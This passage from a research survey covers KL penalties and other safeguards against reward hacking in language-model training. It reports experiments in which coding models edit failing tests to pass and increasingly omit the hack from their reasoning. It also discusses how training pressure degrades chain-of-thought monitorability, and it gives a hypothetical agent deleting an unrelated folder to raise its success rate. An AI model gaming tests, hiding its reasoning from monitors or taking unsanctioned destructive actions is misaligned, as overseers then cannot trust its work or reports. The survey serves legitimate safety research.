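Golechha and colleagues explain the result by treating the penalty as a reward. On average, it has the same effect as giving each token an extra reward of

−β · ln( π(token) / π₀(token) ).

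The trained model loses points for a token if it gives that token a higher probability than the reference did. The instructions prohibited cheating, so the reference seldom wrote about it. If the trained model gives a word that names the exploit a probability of one half, and the reference gave it 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 0.12 points at β = 0.02. This is small compared with the 4 points for a successful hack. But if the hack succeeds whether or not the reasoning mentions it, the model scores 0.12 points higher by leaving the word out.

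The formula for the penalized optimum shows when this happens. Suppose that before training, in one of every 100,000 attempts, the coding assistant writes a plan to edit the failing test, and it carries out half of these plans. In the other attempts it writes about repairing the program, but it still edits the test in one of every 10,000. The table gives the KL divergence of a policy that always writes the plan and edits the test, and of one that always writes about repairing the program and edits the test anyway.

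| Reasoning before the edit | Probability under the reference | Penalty on all tokens (nats) | Penalty on the output only (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the edit | 1 in 200,000 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Does not mention it | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Both policies earn the same reward, so only the penalty affects the choice between them. With a penalty on all tokens, the optimum keeps the reference's odds of 20 to 1 against mentioning an edit, so about 95% of edits go unmentioned. This is true for any β, which helps explain how such a small penalty could have such a large effect.

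The result would reverse if the edit were too complicated to make without writing out a plan. If the assistant made the edit in only one of a billion attempts at honest repair, making it that way would carry a penalty of 20.7 nats, and the optimum would nearly always mention the edit. Golechha and colleagues likewise expect faithful reasoning when a hack depends on it. But when they tested three models on programming and other environments with known flaws, the models could almost always come up with the exploits without written reasoning.

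The researchers also considered whether a model might leave the exploits out of its reasoning because it had memorized them, since the same three worked on every problem. But Olmo's reasoning did mention the same exploits in the runs without a penalty. The divergence measurements also fit the hidden-reward explanation. The reasoning tokens stayed much closer to the reference when the reasoning was unfaithful than when the researchers rewarded faithfulness.

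Google found a similar effect when training put direct pressure on the reasoning. In a small experimental run described in the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

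OpenAI, by contrast, found no clear loss of monitorability after accidentally grading the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning. It still expects that enough of this pressure would damage monitorability, and it aims to avoid it. A KL penalty on all tokens puts similar pressure on the reasoning, so Golechha and colleagues argue that a company that claims not to train on its models' reasoning should also disclose any such penalty.

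### Partial remedies and a possible cost

A developer could penalize the final output but not the reasoning. In the coding assistant example, this reverses the preference, because a plan to edit the test is not penalized and makes the edit likely. When Golechha and colleagues tried this, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half, to about 50%. The improvement may be smaller than the example predicts because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so a penalty on one also changes the other.

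This remedy also removes the anchor that was originally meant to keep the reasoning readable. The UK AISI team does not report whether reasoning became harder to read without a penalty, so its runs show how much the anchor reduces faithfulness, but not the gain in readability that a developer would have to weigh against that.

The researchers also kept the full penalty and subtracted half a point whenever the language model judged the reasoning unfaithful. The judge then rated nearly all of the reasoning faithful. Since the same judge supplied both the reward and the measurement, the trained model may have learned partly to satisfy the judge. The researchers are unsure what side effects this has.

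Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that needs no judge and favours reasoning that carries more information about the model's own output. They tested it on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less monitorable, for instance by compressing it. Monitorability improved in all three.

In the UK AISI experiments, models that cheated openly in their reasoning unexpectedly showed about three times the misalignment rate of models that cheated without mentioning it, on separate tests of other behaviour. The missing KL penalty can't fully explain this, because the rate was also higher in the model trained with both the penalty and the reward for faithful reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons about cheating each time may take on the bad behaviour more deeply, while one that doesn't may only memorize a few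 tricks.

If that is right, dropping the penalty makes hacking easier to notice but lets it spread further into the model's behavior. Fixing the flawed tests would be better, since neither kind of model would then learn to cheat. The evidence for this trade-off comes from three simple exploits, so the trade-off may not hold for the varied flaws in large training runs.

### Other influences on monitorability

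The KL penalty is only one influence on whether overseers can learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning shows (controllability).

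Base models that predicted text better were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

None of these findings isolates the effect of the KL penalty, so they don't favour keeping or dropping it. They instead support the view that much of the change in monitorability comes from making models more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

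The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In December 2025, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the largest scale it then used. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly with more post-training (the stages after pretraining), whereas the November study found that reinforcement learning can raise it. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards, so results from one training run don't reliably predict those of another.

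OpenAI's finding about unwritten reasoning also affects how to interpret the UK AISI result. In the coding assistant example, a KL penalty discouraged any mention of the edit only because the assistant could make it without a written plan. As models get better at working without written reasoning, they will be able to carry out more hacks this way, and a penalty that did little harm to faithfulness in one generation of models could do more harm in the next.

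## Other safeguards that could replace the anchor

Because a KL penalty can't distinguish better answers from reward hacks, four recent methods address errors in the reward more directly. Two are meant to make the penalty unnecessary.

### Pessimistic reward models

As with DPO, comparisons between responses A and B do not constrain a third response, C. Ordinary training may accidentally give C a high score, in which case the policy learns to produce C. A pessimistic reward model gives C a low score unless the data support a higher one.

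Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train such a model with a method they call PET. Starting from an ordinary reward model, PET minimizes

(average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + c · (prediction loss on the comparisons).

At each step, the SFT model generates n responses to a prompt, and the one that the current reward model scores highest is selected. Training then lowers that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy. The last term, with weight c, counteracts this when the lower score would contradict people's recorded preferences. Response C therefore loses its high score, while a response that people clearly preferred keeps most of its score.

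PPO then trains a policy on the pessimistic reward. Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and n = 64. A larger language model compared each summary with a human-written one. The SFT model's summaries won 25.6% of comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
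| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but improved the one trained on the pessimistic reward. The best result is only 0.6 points above ordinary training with a penalty, so on this task PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. PET did better on film reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment and the true reward was known. Without a penalty, it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with an ordinary reward model and a penalty.

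Xu and colleagues also prove that best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward does about as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward model, provided that the data cover the responses the other model would select. Coverage roughly means that any candidate reward model that is accurate on the data is also accurate on those responses. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates.

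The guarantee doesn't extend to PPO. Picking the best of 64 responses moves at most 3.2 nats from the policy that wrote them, while the PPO policy ended 114 nats from the reference. PET had never searched for overrated responses that far away, so the good result with PPO is an experimental finding on one small model.

At 114 nats, the cap on rare behaviour has no practical effect, because a policy could do in every response something that the reference does once in 10⁴⁹ responses. The method also still needs a reference policy, but uses it to train the reward model instead of the policy.

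### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization changes how the policy learns from the reward model without changing the reward model itself. The idea is that many hacks sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. For example, an odd arrangement of brackets may fool a language model judge, while a slightly different one does not.

Write J for the average proxy reward and g for its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The method maximizes

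J − γ · ‖g‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, but training rarely stays exactly at the top. If a parameter is 0.1 away from the top, the squared gradient is 100 on a peak with curvature 100 and only 0.01 on one with curvature 1. The penalty therefore favours broad peaks.

To estimate the penalty's effect, the training code computes the gradient g, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. In one set of mathematics experiments, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the extra 90 milliseconds added little to the total time.

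*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* connects flatness to accuracy by assuming that similar responses have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two similar responses very different scores, it must then be wrong about the difference. Let m be the most that the true rewards of two similar responses can differ, and let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are similar but have proxy scores more than K apart. For K above m, the proxy's prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

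2 · (σ(K) − σ(m))² · P.

With m = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022 nats. Avoiding steep differences in the proxy removes this source of error, but the proxy may have others.

The experiments compared the method to a KL penalty, tuning the strength of each. The table gives win rates against reference answers for instruction following, and true accuracy for school mathematics.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
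|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, language model judge | 0.5 billion | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model judge | 1.5 billion | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, program | 0.5 billion | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, program | 1.5 billion | 72.4% | 75.7% |

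Gradient regularization did better in every row, without any reference policy. Its advantage over a KL penalty was largest when the reward model was weak. In the run on harder mathematics, it also prevented the late decline on the hardest fifth of questions, where accuracy rose from 15.4% at step 250 to 16.2% at step 1,000.

### When a hack is not a narrow peak

The September 2026 paper *Verifier Errors in RLVR* objects that the theory depends on assumptions about the true reward that a developer may have no grounds to make. Gradient regularization uses only the checker's scores and the policy, so it can't guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers. In the extreme case of a checker that accepts everything, the gradient is zero and the method changes nothing, even if every answer is wrong. In one of the paper's small simulations, hacks became more common both with and without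 gradient regularization.

The objection concerns guarantees, so it doesn't contradict the experimental gains, but it helps show where they might stop. The coding assistant can edit a failing test in many ways, and nearly all of them make the test pass. This hack therefore sits on a plateau of high reward, and gradient regularization could even favour it over a delicate repair that one wrong character would break. The paper that proposed the method acknowledges that the method may favour flat but wrong solutions, though its experiments showed no case of this. It also concedes that the smoothness assumption may fail for mathematical reasoning, where perhaps only one answer deserves a reward.

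### Updates the reward model might get backwards

If the reward model gets the sign of a response's advantage wrong, GRPO reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces SignCert-PO, a method that measures how easily each sign could flip and adjusts the update accordingly.

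A typical reward model converts a response into a list of numbers h, called features, and its last layer computes the score w · h + b. Let h̄ be the average features of a group of responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is then

A = w · (h − h̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing w by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε · ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length |A| / ‖h − h̄‖. SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst case, which is

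A · (1 − ε · ‖h − h̄‖ / |A|).

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, but the first response's features are 1 unit from the group's average and the second's are 8 units away. With ε = 0.5, their advantages become 1.5 and −2. Training still reinforces the first response but now suppresses the second, whose high score depends on unusual features. The developer sets ε by choosing what share of responses should have their updates reversed. In one set of tests the share was 40%.

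The table shows how often the trained models beat reference answers, according to a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. Both kinds of reinforcement learning included a KL penalty.

| Task | Policy | SFT model | Without SignCert-PO | With SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries | Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
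| Summaries | Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions | Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

Ono and colleagues also tried stronger KL penalties with the smallest Pythia model. These kept the policy closer to the reference, but none reached as high a true reward as SignCert-PO. Early stopping wouldn't have matched it either, because the ordinary run's true reward peaked at about 100 nats, and that peak was below SignCert-PO's final level. The researchers attribute SignCert-PO's advantage to its control over which direction the policy moves.

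SignCert-PO still needs some anchoring. With β reduced to 0.001, true reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, and Ono and colleagues say the method doesn't remove the need for a KL penalty.

The size of SignCert-PO's advantage is also uncertain. The paper on gradient regularization reports a 62.2% win rate for GRPO with a tuned KL penalty on the same summarization task, using the same Pythia model size and the same stronger reward model as judge. That is slightly above SignCert-PO's 60.0% and about three times the baseline of 21.0%. The two projects probably trained their proxies differently. In Ono and colleagues' own tests, the benefit of SignCert-PO shrank as the proxy learned from more comparisons. Ono and colleagues also chose settings using the true reward on the evaluation prompts, which a developer couldn't do in practice.

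### Several rewards around a trusted one

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for correctness and one for brevity. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on the sum can cause hacking even if each reward is reasonable on its own. Suppose a bare guess always earns one point for brevity, and a full solution earns one point for correctness with probability 0.9. The guess has the higher average reward, so training eventually produces only guesses, even if the model starts out writing mostly full solutions.

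Giving brevity less weight in the reward may not help, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the weight. When none of eight sampled responses to a hard problem is correct and only one is brief, the brief response gets an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity is worth 1 point or 0.1.

Trust-anchored gating (TAG) gives credit for the other rewards only when a response earns the trusted one. With a trusted reward T, an auxiliary reward S and a weight λ, the combined reward is

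T · (1 + λS) / (1 + λ).

At λ = 1, a correct answer earns 1 if it is brief and 0.5 if it is long, and a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length. In a simplified model with three actions, Li and colleagues prove that with these rewards, GRPO's average update leads from any starting point to the action that favours correctness.

The method was tested on mathematics with two auxiliary rewards. One rewarded answers under 200 tokens. The other rewarded negative final answers, a deliberate flaw because only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. "Solved" means that at least one of four attempts was correct.

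| Training reward | Brevity: solved | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: solved | Negative answers: share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

The 90–10 weighting resisted the negative-answer flaw in this model, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed under the same weighting. TAG avoided collapse in both models.

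TAG's procedure for choosing the trusted reward uses the reference policy again. The developer trains a copy of the base model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward that moved its copy the least, measured by KL divergence per token. For the smaller model, training on correctness moved the copy 0.29 nats per token, and training on brevity moved it 3.47. The procedure chose correctness in every setting tested.

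Small drift is weak evidence that a reward deserves trust, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In the digit-replacement experiment with a faulty checker, a policy that always hacked would have been closer to the starting model than one that was always correct. A reward that the base model already earns, such as one for answering in English, would cause almost no drift. If TAG selected that reward, correctness and brevity would compete as before.

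### What each method relies on

| Method | What developers must trust | What it limits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The reference policy | Average divergence from the reference | Hacks that the reference already produces |
| Pessimistic reward model | The comparisons, and their coverage of good responses | High scores that the comparisons don't support | Responses far beyond those searched in training |
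| Gradient regularization | That similar responses deserve similar rewards | Steep changes in the proxy reward, with no strict bound | Hacks that work in many variants |
| SignCert-PO | The reward model's features, and a guess at the error in its last layer | Credit for responses whose advantage could easily change sign | Errors in the features, and collapse under a very weak KL penalty |
| TAG | One reward among several | Credit for other rewards when the trusted one is absent | Flaws in the trusted reward |

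Apart from the KL penalty, these methods mostly keep the reward accurate or keep one reward ahead of another, rather than protecting norms that nobody wrote into a reward. Suppose the coding assistant's reward is accurate and depends only on whether it repairs the program. Deleting an unrelated folder before the repair raises its success rate from 80% to 100%, and the reference policy does this once in 1,000 attempts. Pessimism and SignCert-PO have no reward error to correct here. Gradient regularization has no narrow peak to avoid, and TAG gives full credit because the repair is correct.

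A KL penalty would discourage the deletion only if it is strong enough. The optimal policy deletes the folder in 0.7% of attempts at β = 0.1, but in 96% at β = 0.02. Many reasoning models trained with a penalty have used a β far below either value, so removing the penalty would have taken away little of this protection.

These safeguards can still preserve some unwritten norms when violations look unfamiliar to the reward model, because preference data contain many norms that nobody stated. For example, people rarely prefer gibberish, so a pessimistic reward model can learn to score it low, and SignCert-PO discounts responses with unusual features. Ordinary writing quality evidently survived a very large divergence in the PET experiment, since the judge rated the unpenalized policy's summaries about as highly as those from KL-penalized training. The experiments measured summaries, sentiment,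 instruction following, mathematics and programming, so they provide no direct evidence about refusals, honesty or side effects.

Developers could use TAG's gate to enforce a norm directly, for example by giving credit for a repair only if no unrelated file has changed, but they would have to think of the norm first. Methods that cover unlisted harms tend to bring back a baseline. The pessimistic imitator needs a person to imitate, a chi-squared penalty needs a base policy, and an impact penalty needs a default state of the world.

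Audits are another possibility, since a person who reads a whole transcript can object to the deletion of a folder even if nobody had thought to forbid it. In the digit-replacement experiment, auditing a quarter of accepted answers gave 95.2% correctness, two percentage points less than auditing all of them. Those audits checked only whether an answer was correct. Audits would protect other norms only if the auditors saw everything the system did and recognized the harm.
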